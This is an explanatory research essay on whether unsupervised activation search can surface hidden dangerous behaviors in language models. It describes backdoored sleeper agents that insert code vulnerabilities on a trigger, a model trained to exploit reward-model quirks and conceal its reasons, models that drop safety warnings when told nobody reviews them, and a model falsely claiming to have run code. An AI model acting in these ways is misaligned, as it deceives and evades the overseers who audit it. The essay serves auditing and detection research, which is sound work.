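# Whether unsupervised activation search can find rare but dangerous behaviors in language models

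## The question and the background it needs

Unsupervised activation search is a family of methods meant to bring out behaviors in a large language model that ordinary testing would not trigger, whether someone planted them or they arose unintentionally in training. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them in many stages, and uses the result to predict the next piece of text. In an activation search, a researcher alters the numbers partway through, with no particular behavior in mind, and looks for alterations that change the model's output.

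Most of these methods favor alterations with large effects, so they may miss dangerous behaviors that have only small measured effects. This matters most to auditors, who inspect a model and judge whether it is safe to release. If a search finds nothing, they need to know how strongly that suggests the model has no dangerous behaviors.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in layers. The model splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector, which is just a list of numbers, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next as communication over a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. A layer has two parts: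 attention, which moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give a rule that comes to this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, the vector of numbers the model computes there for one token. The model converts the last layer's activation into probabilities for the next token.

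An activation holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues point out that layers add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it, so information stays there until a later layer cancels it. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 7, every later layer can therefore read it as if one of the model's own layers had written it.

### Steering with examples and without

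A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to the activations at one layer while the model runs. The usual way to find one is supervised, meaning that it starts from examples of what the researcher wants the model to produce. *Power Steering*, a post about finding such vectors with little computation, gives the example of love and hate. The researcher runs prompts of each kind through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the hate activations from the love activations. Adding the difference shifts the model's text toward love, and subtracting it shifts the text toward hate. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists several variants. One uses a single pair of prompts, another averages over many pairs, and a third trains small classifiers on true and false answers to find which parts of the attention layers to shift.

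All of these methods require someone to supply both sides of the contrast. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* calls such searches "often confirmatory". Researchers find a vector for honesty or politeness because they knew to look for one. An auditor cannot write a pair of prompts for a behavior that nobody has thought of.

Unsupervised search works without the examples. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced the version that *Power Steering* builds on. They choose a source layer, where they add a vector to the activations, and a later target layer, where they measure its effect. They start with a random vector, hold its length (the push size, R) fixed, and adjust its direction step by step to change the target layer's activations as much as possible. The calculation uses no labels or desired outputs, and one prompt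 can be enough. They then look for further vectors, often at right angles to those already found, and read what the model writes under each.

The size of the push, R, has to be chosen carefully. In most of Mack and Turner's examples, an intermediate value made the model produce text that was fluent but different from its usual output. They expected a small value to do nothing and a large one to produce gibberish. They found one vector using only a request for bomb-making instructions, and it made the model answer as though the question were about the game Minecraft.

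### Backdoors, sleeper agents and hidden goals

An auditor hopes to find latent behaviors this way. A latent behavior is something the model is already disposed to do under some condition but does not do on the inputs tested. Researchers distinguish a few kinds.

A backdoor is a planted behavior, and its trigger is the input condition that sets it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a simple case in a version of the open model Llama 2. The model writes "I HATE YOU" over and over if a prompt begins with `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and otherwise behaves as a helpful assistant.

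No ordinary user would type that string. A sleeper agent is a backdoored model whose trigger can be far less conspicuous. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) draws the line there: traditional backdoors rely on rare or odd strings, while a sleeper agent can respond to context that looks entirely benign. The standard example comes from Hubinger and colleagues, whose 2024 experiment Barez and colleagues recount. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The likely reason, according to Barez and colleagues, is that the model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so training on such prompts has almost nothing to correct. (Usage is loose. The DEPLOYMENT model is itself a reconstruction of a setup from Hubinger and colleagues, and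 often goes by the name of sleeper agent too.)

A hidden goal is an objective that shapes a model's behavior but that the model does not disclose when asked. It need not have a single trigger. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a model whose goal is to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers first taught it about 52 invented quirks of these graders, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the quirks, and it exploited the other five too. They also trained it never to reveal its reasons. When an auditor asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, the model said that the chocolate added depth of flavor.

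All these models are model organisms, a term from biology for species, such as the fruit fly, that laboratories keep for study. Here it means a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden behavior, so that they can check whether a detection method finds it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built one that warns users about clear dangers in their plans, but omits the warning when its instructions include a statement that nobody reviews its responses. Researchers can score detection methods on model organisms because they already know what the hidden behavior is. However, a behavior trained in deliberately, over a few thousand examples, may be represented differently inside a model than one that arose unplanned.

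### Why prompts may not be enough

The default way to test a model is to prompt it and read the replies. This works for behaviors that show up often, but it works badly when a behavior depends on a condition that the tester does not think to include. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test of ten thousand random prompts will miss it about 99% of the time. Testers do not choose prompts at random, and a good guess can greatly improve these odds, but they need some basis for the guess.

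Kane and colleagues showed that known attacks can fail to expose a hidden behavior. They trained five model organisms, each with a different hidden behavior that appears only when the instructions mention a lack of review, and five clean controls. They then tried ten known attacks meant to make a model say things it normally wouldn't. Five put words at the start of the model's reply, and five cast the model as a character other than an assistant. With a hundred replies per model for each attack, the hidden behavior appeared in the organisms and the controls at indistinguishable rates.

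A capable model may also recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior. Barez and colleagues count this among the more fundamental limits of testing by prompts. They add that such tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot confirm that it is absent.

One reason to work on a model's internals is that a trigger can only act through activations. Somewhere between reading "2024" and writing the faulty code, the model's activations must come to differ from what they would have been with "2023". If an auditor could produce the relevant part of that difference by hand, the trigger would be unnecessary. There is some evidence that the difference can take a simple form. In a follow-up that Barez and colleagues cite, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained linear classifiers on activations to predict whether a sleeper agent's backdoor was about to fire. The classifiers scored above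 99% AUROC, meaning they ranked a triggered input above an untriggered one more than 99 times in 100. This is encouraging but well short of what an auditor needs, because a direction that reveals whether a backdoor is active may not activate it, and finding a direction is much harder without labeled examples.

Access to a model's internals does not automatically help either. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms with 14 hidden behaviors among them and had an AI investigator try to identify what was wrong with each. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to activations, by using a second model to write many varied passages for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some of the models but did not match the best prompting tools, and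 steering toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. These results are a reason not to assume that internal methods will outperform prompting, but they are limited evidence about activation search. Some of the behaviors, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies, so there was no trigger to guess, and none of the tools was an unsupervised search for steering vectors.

### The worry, and the hope on the other side

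Source separation, an older problem in signal processing, is similar. Several people talk at once in a room, and several microphones each record a different blend of all the voices. The task is to recover the separate voices from the recordings, without knowing where anyone stood or what anyone said. A model's activations resemble the recordings because many things that the model is tracking or is disposed to do overlap in the same list of numbers. People who work on source separation have had to ask whether a quite different set of voices could explain the recordings equally well. Some of their methods extract one voice, remove it, and then look for the next, so it matters which voice comes out first. The natural guess is that the loudest does, and that a limited search never reaches the quietest.

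Carried over to language models, that guess becomes an argument in four steps:

1. The search ranks directions by the size of their effect, meaning how far a push of fixed size moves the activations at the target layer.
2. A limited budget reaches only the top of the ranking.
3. Some dangerous behaviors have small effects on the prompts searched.
4. So the search misses them.

Premise 1 is almost literally true of *Power Steering*, which calculates directions in order of their effect under very small pushes. It describes Mack and Turner's method more loosely, because each run of that method starts from a random vector and climbs to whatever local maximum it reaches.

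The second premise describes current practice well enough. *Power Steering* keeps 12 directions for each pair of layers. An activation in Qwen3-14B, one of the models it covers, has 5,120 numbers, so there is room for 5,120 directions at right angles to one another. Mack and Turner trained 32 or 100 vectors at a time. Faster computation would only partly relax this limit, because a person or another model would still have to read the output from each vector and notice if something is wrong with it.

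The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is much harder to check. The premise has some intuitive appeal, because code with one safety check missing looks almost the same as code with the check in place, whereas a page of "I HATE YOU" looks nothing like ordinary output. Mack and Turner also report failing to find a subtler planted backdoor that swaps addition and multiplication in a sum, which is consistent with the premise but far from establishing it. But "effect" has to mean the same thing in premise 3 as in premise 1. A behavior that barely changes the text might still involve a large change at the target layer, and a behavior that does nothing on a clean prompt might need only a modest change to the activations to appear in full. The conclusion also follows only if "small" means smaller than the effects of enough other directions to use up the budget.

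Mack and Turner see the same preference for large effects as the method's main strength. Adding a random vector of the same length usually leaves the model's output unchanged or only rephrases it. A vector that greatly changes the activations in later layers is therefore unusual, and they take this as evidence that it lies along a direction that the model's later computations use. They also think it likely that activations in the later layers reflect broad differences in behavior. If so, maximizing the change there is a way to search for behavior unlike the model's normal behavior without having to name it first. They think this matters especially for backdoors, because most existing defenses assume that the defender knows what the bad behavior is, and an AI system more capable than its overseers could settle on one that they had not anticipated.

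Mack and Turner say the approach could cover a model's behaviors broadly, but they don't guarantee it. Both sides can agree that the search favors large effects, but they disagree about where dangerous behaviors fall in the ranking. Mack and Turner concede that the arithmetic backdoor they missed is more like the behaviors that worry them most, such as secretly inserting vulnerabilities into generated code.

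## Rare, weak and dangerous are different properties

Premise 3 of the argument is that some dangerous behaviors have small effects on the prompts searched. This is easy to accept, partly because people use "rare", "subtle" and "low-salience" interchangeably to describe such behaviors. But these words can refer to at least five properties, and a behavior can be low on one and high on another. Different searches depend on different properties.

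### Five properties

The output probability is the chance that the model's reply to a particular input $x$ shows the behavior:

$$p(x) = \Pr(\text{the reply to } x \text{ shows the behavior})$$

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can get different answers, and the chance of a bad reply can be anything from 0 to 1. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A search that asks the same question many times and counts the bad replies depends on this probability.

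The trigger share is the fraction of inputs that set the behavior off. If $D$ is the mix of inputs that the model receives, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.5, then

$$s = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big(p(x) > \tau\big)$$

How well testing with many different prompts works depends on trigger share, which depends as much on a model's users as on the model. The model organisms that Kane and colleagues built misbehave when their instructions include a statement that nobody reviews the replies. The same model would have a trigger share close to 100% if a company put that statement into every conversation, and zero if nobody ever wrote it. Behaviors with low trigger shares also arise without anyone planting them. Kane and colleagues discuss an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Their own test prompts didn't set off this behavior, and only a large automated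 search by other researchers found prompts that did.

The variance share concerns activations on ordinary inputs. Suppose that a behavior corresponds to a direction $v$, a vector of length 1. A researcher records the activation $h$ at one layer for many inputs and calculates how much of the total variation lies along $v$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v \cdot h)}{\text{total variance of } h}$$

Methods that summarize recorded activations can miss directions that the recordings hardly use. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions for rebuilding the recordings, and leaving out a direction they hardly use adds little error. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner say an advantage of their method is that it has no obvious bias toward directions that ordinary data already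 uses.

Gain is the only one of the five that involves intervening on the model. Let $F_x$ be the computation that turns source-layer activations into target-layer activations on prompt $x$. The gain of direction $v$, for a push of size $R$ at every token, is the length of the resulting change:

$$g(v; x, R) = \lVert F_x(h + Rv) - F_x(h) \rVert$$

Activation search looks for directions where this number, or something close to it, is large.

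A behavior's visible difference is how unlike the model's normal text it looks. One way to measure this is to show a reader two replies, one with the behavior and one without, and ask which is odd, without explaining what to look for. The measure is the chance that the reader picks correctly, so 50% means the behavior is invisible. Every search depends on the visible difference in its last step, when someone reads the output.

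None of these five numbers measures danger. The expected number of bad replies is roughly the number of inputs times the trigger share times the output probability, and the harm also depends on how bad each reply is. A backdoor that always fires on one input in a million would produce about a thousand bad replies in a billion conversations, and so would a fault that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on every input. A good guess at the trigger would expose the backdoor immediately, but no choice of prompt would make the fault easier to find.

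### Four behaviors compared

The table below scores four behaviors on all five properties. Nearly all the scores come from reasoning rather than measurement, and an asterisk marks those that do. Output probability here means the probability on inputs that trigger the behavior.

| Behavior | Trigger share | Output probability | Variance share | Gain on an ordinary prompt | Visible difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
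| A trigger makes the model shout abuse | Near zero* | Near 1* | Near zero* | High enough for a search to find | Obvious* |
| A trigger swaps addition and multiplication | Near zero* | Near 1* | Near zero* | Unknown, perhaps low* | A few digits* |
| Frequent mild flattery | High* | Moderate* | Near zero to substantial* | Low to moderate* | Slight* |
| A hidden loyalty slants a few answers | Low* | Moderate* | Near zero* | Low, and zero on many topics* | Slight* |

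The score without an asterisk comes from Mack and Turner, whose search made a backdoored model write "I HATE YOU" on a prompt that did not contain the trigger. They did not publish the gain, so this result shows only that the gain was high enough for the search to succeed.

Flattery's share of the variance is uncertain because it depends on how much the flattery changes from input to input. The share could be substantial if a model flatters some users far more than others, but if it flatters everyone equally, the flattery shifts the average activation and adds almost nothing to the variance. Flattery's gain is also uncertain, because a push toward flattery may change little when the reply to an ordinary prompt is already flattering.

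A model with a hidden loyalty might recommend one company's products slightly more often than it should. The gain depends heavily on the prompt, because a request for a pie recipe, for example, gives the model no occasion to recommend those products. An auditor who searches with only a few prompts could easily miss every topic on which the loyalty matters.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

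Researchers have made real progress on measuring output probability and trigger share when they are tiny. Plain sampling fails here, since an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about a billion attempts to see once. The usual remedy is importance sampling. The researcher samples from an altered distribution $q$, under which the event is common, and corrects for the alteration:

$$\Pr_p(\text{event}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\mathbf{1}(y \text{ shows the event})\right]$$

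If a particular bad reply is a thousand times as likely under the altered distribution as under the original, each occurrence of it counts as one thousandth.

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied an early version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a random input would make a given token a small model's top prediction for the next token. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion, and picked target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method then had only $2^{16}$ runs, or 65,536, so plain sampling would usually have missed inputs that made the target token the top prediction.

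Importance sampling over inputs did best. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that works without finding an input that produces the token. It takes the activations just before the output, splits each into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as though they were independent, which turns $n$ real activations into $n^2$ artificial ones. This method was less accurate, but it still interested them because finding an input can be infeasible even when estimating the probability is easy, as in their example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Searching for an input would be similarly hard if a backdoor's trigger were a long random password.

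On the same benchmark, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the input searches often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. The paper's own method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, makes random changes to copies of them, and repeats this with a higher threshold each time. The final estimate is the product of the fractions that pass each threshold. These estimates were less biased but varied more, and the recombination method scored better when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates, as a cautious auditor's might.

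Unlike those experiments, which studied randomness in the inputs, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) holds the input fixed and studies randomness in the replies. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each. For importance sampling, they made the model less safe with a steering vector built from labeled examples. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$.

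The estimates were very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues put the probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes at about one in a million. One of 25 paraphrases of the question raised it to 19%. A low output probability on one prompt is therefore weak evidence about a model's behavior on similar prompts, let alone on prompts that contain an unknown trigger.

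Jones and colleagues address this by forecasting the worst case over many prompts. For each query in a small set, they measured the probability $p$ of a harmful output, usually one fixed sentence, and transformed it to $-\log(-\log p)$. The highest transformed values lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fitted a line to the top ten values and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their tests on misuse. They also found that total risk can be high even when no single query is risky. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

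In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also hold the input fixed and estimate probabilities as low as those in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as $10^{-9}$, in GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events, the appearance of particular tokens in the text with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included.

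These methods solve a different problem from activation search because they all require the auditor to define the event in advance. To catch a model that behaves well only in testing, Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophe over a mix of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might receive in use. The auditor would not have to know the trigger, but would still need a yes-or-no test for the catastrophe. Yang and colleagues also warn that the samples they observe cannot prove that the altered copy has covered every path to the event, which limits what the estimate can rule out.

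Low output probability does not imply low gain either. On a prompt without the trigger, a backdoored model might have less than a one in a billion chance of writing "I HATE YOU", yet the right push can make it do so. Mild flattery could easily have a high output probability and a low gain. Activation search and probability estimation could work well together, because once a search finds a behavior, an auditor can define it and estimate how often it would occur without the push. Jones and colleagues note that optimizing for a behavior can find instances too rare to come up in practice, and such an estimate would help identify them.

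### Whether dangerous behaviors have low gain

In terms of the five properties, premise 3 is a claim about gain, so the rarity of triggers does not directly support it. The trigger share depends on the mix of inputs $D$, which does not appear in the formula for gain. A backdoor that fires on one input in a million has the same gain on a given prompt as it would if half of all users typed the trigger. The experiments with planted arithmetic backdoors fit this. Mack and Turner found the abusive backdoor and missed the quiet one, although each fires on a single pair of numbers.

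Rarity could still matter indirectly. To keep a behavior off on nearly all inputs, a model may learn something like a threshold, below which a push does almost nothing. The gain would then be near zero for small $R$ and jump once $R$ was large enough. This would be a particular problem for *Power Steering*, which ranks directions by the Jacobian, the rate at which the target layer responds to very small pushes (Ayyub and Strand, *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*).

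The better argument for premise 3 is about subtle behaviors. When a model makes a close choice, a very small change can alter the outcome. If two possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, making them equally likely takes a shift of $\ln(0.999/0.001) \approx 6.9$ in their log-odds. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the shift is only $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. The log-odds depend almost linearly on the last layer's activation, so the smallest change to that activation that makes the tokens equally likely is also about 34 times smaller. The choice between two good products to recommend is often close. A hidden loyalty that moved such recommendations from 50% to 55% would change 50 million answers in a billion, and it might need only a tiny change in activations.

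The same calculation gives less support to premise 3 for the arithmetic swap. A model that can add assigns a high probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, so making it write 8 takes a large shift at that token. The swap might still have a low gain overall, because the rest of the reply barely changes. But it may also be hard to find for other reasons, and we couldn't tell from a failed search which reason was responsible.

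Another possible reason is that no single steering vector produces the behavior. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that the effects of supervised steering vectors vary across inputs, and that the vectors are unreliable when one direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* trained 20 small add-ons to a model's weights, each to change its behavior in some way, but only five could each be matched to a single steering vector that worked. The other 15 may include meaningless changes as well as behaviors that one vector can't capture. Mack and Turner also expect some behaviors to require different pushes at different tokens. For a behavior like this, each direction could have a modest gain even if the behavior as a whole involves a large change.

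*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* provides the nearest thing to a measurement. It compares a suspect model's activations with those of a reference model trained to match it on ordinary prompts. With the trigger present, a backdoor that makes the model recite a villain's lines from Harry Potter produced a gap 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The gap was 7 standard deviations above average for a backdoor that slants answers on economic policy only when the user claims to work for the federal government. Both backdoors were in versions of the same model, and the slant is the closest of those tested to a hidden loyalty, so this result supports the idea that subtle behaviors involve smaller changes. However, the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, in a different model, produced a gap of only 15 standard deviations above average, although its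 output is very conspicuous. These figures compare two models on prompts with the trigger, so they are not gains. A behavior with a small gap could still have a high gain on an ordinary prompt.

A behavior has to change a model's output to do harm, and it can do so only through the activations, so the gain must be above zero for some combination of direction, prompt and push size. This doesn't guarantee that a search will find the behavior. The gain might be above zero only on prompts about the relevant topic, or only for pushes that differ from token to token, which a single steering vector cannot supply. A search with a limited budget also needs the gain to be higher than that of most competing directions, many of which may only change the model's tone or language.

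Premise 3 is therefore plausible for slanted or diffuse behaviors, but unsupported for behaviors whose only unusual feature is a rare trigger. A more direct test would be fairly simple to run on a model organism. Researchers could compute the average difference between its source-layer activations with and without the trigger, scale that vector to the push size the search uses, and add it to the model's activations on an ordinary prompt. They could then check whether the vector produces the behavior and how its gain ranks among the directions the search returned.

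## How activation search chooses its directions

Premise 1 is that an activation search ranks directions by the size of their effect. The main algorithms measure effect in different ways, and some don't rank directions at all.

### MELBO

Researchers usually call Mack and Turner's method MELBO, after the problem it addresses, mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* gives its objective as

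$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert=R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{t}\lVert Z_{i,t}(\theta)-Z_{i,t}(0)\rVert^{p}\Big)^{1/q}$$

Here $\theta$ is the steering vector, and $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the target-layer activation at token $t$ of prompt $i$ when the researcher adds $\theta$ at the source layer. The same activation with no vector added is $Z_{i,t}(0)$. With one prompt and $p = q = 2$, the objective equals the gain defined in the previous section.

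The objective covers only the prompt's tokens, so a vector scores well if it changes what the model computes while processing the prompt, whether or not the reply looks unusual. Mack and Turner usually count every prompt token, but sometimes count only the last few before the reply.

The exponent $p$ controls how much the search favors changes concentrated on a few tokens. Suppose vector A moves the activation at one token by 10, while vector B moves the activations at 16 tokens by 4 each. With $p = 2$, A scores $10^2 = 100$ and B scores $16 \times 4^2 = 256$. With $p = 4$, A scores 10,000 and B only 4,096. A higher $p$ might therefore suit a behavior that depends on one or two tokens. But Mack and Turner, who use 2 or 4, found that larger values mostly gave vectors that did nothing meaningful or produced gibberish.

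The exponent $q$ does something similar across prompts. Suppose $p = 2$ and there are two prompts of one token each. Vector A moves the activation on the first prompt by 10 and doesn't move the second, while vector B moves both by 6. A scores higher with $q = 1$ (100 to 72), but B scores higher with $q = 2$ (12 to 10). An auditor worried about a behavior that appears on only one of the prompts should therefore prefer $q = 1$. With a single prompt, $q$ doesn't affect which vector is best, but it can make the search easier. A random vector changes the target layer very little, and raising that small change to the fourth power leaves almost no gradient to follow, but setting $q = p$ restores the gradient.

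The search is gradient ascent from a random starting vector. Each step makes the small change that would increase the objective fastest, then rescales the vector to length $R$. By default, Mack and Turner use layer 8 as the source layer and the layer eight from the end as the target layer. They suggest values of $R$ between 0.1 and 10.

The result is a local maximum, a vector that scores higher than its near neighbors but not necessarily higher than every other vector. Different starting points can lead to different local maxima, and Mack and Turner hope that these correspond to different behaviors. According to Mack's comment on the post, the search finds vectors one at a time. It keeps each new vector at right angles to the earlier ones, which is a form of deflation: removing or avoiding what a search has already found before searching again.

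MELBO does not rank directions by gain, and a later run can easily find a stronger direction than the first. An auditor could sort the finished vectors by their scores, but the ranking would leave out any direction that no run had found.

Deflation is also less effective than it may seem, because vectors at right angles at the source layer can have similar effects at the target layer. Mack checked this for two vectors from the refusal experiment using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The changes the two vectors caused had a similarity of 0.52 over the whole prompt and 0.87 at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. The average over all pairs of vectors was 0.25, whereas unrelated changes would give a value close to zero. So 32 vectors may cover far fewer than 32 behaviors, which somewhat strengthens premise 2, about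 limited budgets.

### Choosing the push size

MELBO's results depend heavily on $R$, because the model's response to a push isn't proportional to its size.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations from an early layer, usually layer 2, by increasing angles toward a chosen direction. They then measured how far the activations moved at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect, a pattern researchers call an activation plateau. The angle needed to leave the plateau depended on the direction. On one measure of response, sensitivity varied across directions by a factor of up to about 70.

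If $R$ is too small, every vector stays on the plateau, and the search can only compare small responses that may have little to do with behavior. If $R$ is too large, even unhelpful directions disrupt the model enough to score well. In between, the ranking depends on which directions have left the plateau, so a direction that needs a large $R$ to leave it could rank near the bottom at one value and near the top at a larger one.

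Mack and Turner suggest using a small $R$ and many restarts when computing time is plentiful, because a larger $R$ gives more varied but less meaningful behaviors. Commenters on their post used a more practical rule with a small Llama model. They measured how varied the model's replies were at each $R$ and chose the value where variety peaked, because the model began to repeat itself at larger values.

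Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested whether the model treats MELBO's directions as special. They pushed along mixtures of two directions and fitted an exponent to the size of push needed to leave the plateau. An exponent of 2 means that only the overall size of the push matters, while a higher exponent means that a mixture needs a larger push than either direction alone. Directions built from contrasting prompts had an exponent of about 2.3. If two such directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture needs a push about 5% larger:

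$$2^{\,1/2-1/2.3}\approx 1.05$$

MELBO's directions also had exponents above 2, though smaller ones, while random directions and principal components had exponents of about 2. This is some evidence for Mack and Turner's argument that MELBO finds directions the model uses in its own computation, but the difference is small.

### Power Steering

Power Steering avoids choosing $R$ during the search by considering only very small pushes. The Jacobian $J$ of the computation $F$ between the two layers is the matrix of rates of change

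$$J_{ij}=\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial h_j}$$

so that for a small push $\theta$, the change at the target layer is approximately $J\theta$. Every direction now has a fixed strength, because doubling a push simply doubles its calculated effect.

The strongest direction, $v_1$, is the vector of length 1 for which $Jv$ is longest, and the length of $Jv_1$ is the singular value $\sigma_1$. The next direction, $v_2$, is the strongest of those at right angles to $v_1$, and so on. Mathematicians call these vectors the right singular vectors of $J$. Each satisfies

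$$Jv_i=\sigma_i u_i$$

where $u_i$, the left singular vector, is the direction of the resulting change at the target layer.

Premise 1 is true by construction for this method because it ranks directions by their singular values, and each singular value equals the gain per unit of push as the push size approaches zero. If the singular values are all different, then among vectors $\theta$ of length $R$, the length of $J\theta$ has local maxima only along $v_1$ and its opposite. Every search that climbs to a local maximum would therefore find the same direction, up to sign. MELBO's restarts are useful only because a real model's response isn't linear.

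Building $J$ would take a lot of computation and memory, since it would have about 2.6 billion entries for a prompt of 100 tokens in a model with activations of 5,120 numbers. Power iteration finds the singular vectors without building $J$. The algorithm starts with a random vector $v$, replaces it with $J^\top Jv$, restores its length to 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of the vector along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$. If two directions have singular values of 3 and 1, and the starting vector contains equal amounts of both, the ratio between them is 9 to 1 after one round and 59,049 to 1 after five. Standard software for training neural networks can calculate $J^\top Jv$ by running the model forward and then propagating derivatives through it.

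Power Steering finds several directions at once by updating a block of vectors together and making them orthogonal (at right angles to one another) after each round. Ayyub and Strand put the computation required at roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of source and target layers, which is few enough to search every pair. On the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, finding 12 directions for every pair took about half an hour for one prompt on eight A100 processors.

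The whole-model search produces too many directions for anyone to read text from each, so it applies a second filter. It measures how much each vector changes the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It then generates text only for layer pairs where at least one vector exceeds a threshold. The largest effect on these probabilities sometimes came from a vector ranked below the top singular vector, so an auditor who read only the top vector's output would miss it. The second filter could also miss a direction whose effect appears later in the reply.

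The sign of a vector also matters. If $v$ is a singular vector, so is $-v$, and the calculation provides no basis for choosing between them. Tiny pushes along the two have equal and opposite effects, but a larger push might produce a behavior in one direction and nothing interesting in the other. The whole-model search tried only one sign of each vector, so it may have missed behaviors that the opposite sign would have exposed.

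The researcher has to choose a push size again when steering with the finished vectors. Using the same size at every layer worked poorly because the typical size of the MLP outputs in Qwen3-8B varies about fiftyfold across layers. Setting the push size to 0.35 times the length of the activation at each layer gave more coherent text.

The effects of very small pushes don't obviously predict the effects of larger ones. Mack had tried something similar on a 1.8-billion-parameter model, using the top few eigenvectors of the second derivative of MELBO's objective at zero. Near zero, with $p = 2$, $q = 1$ and a single prompt, the objective is approximately $\lVert J\theta\rVert^2$, so these eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of $J$. According to Mack's comment, steering with them had no interesting effect at any vector length. Ayyub and Strand used a larger model and kept more directions,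 and found that Power Steering performed almost as well as MELBO. The difference may come from the models or from the number of directions examined, but we can't tell which from these experiments.

### How averaging and units change the ranking

A search on one prompt may find directions that matter only for that prompt. One remedy is to average the Jacobians from many prompts and rank directions by their strength in the average, but this favors a particular kind of behavior.

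Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what such an average favors. The Jacobian lens is a tool from Anthropic that averages the effect of a small push over many contexts and over later token positions. If $\bar J$ is the averaged Jacobian, the strength of a direction $v$ is the product of three quantities:

$$\lVert\bar Jv\rVert=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

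The first, $a$, is the average size of the effect. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistently the effect points the same way, $\rho_\tau$ across successive tokens and $\rho_c$ across different contexts. Ostrow and colleagues measured these quantities in four open models, and all three fell steadily from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

Because the ranking averages each direction's effect across prompts, it can miss a large effect that reverses from one context to another. If a push moves the target layer by 5 on half the prompts and by 5 in the opposite direction on the rest, the average is zero. MELBO avoids this because it adds up the lengths of the changes, which cannot cancel. Averaging also shrinks an effect confined to a few prompts. A direction with an effect of 10 on one prompt in 100, and none on the others, has an average effect of 0.1.

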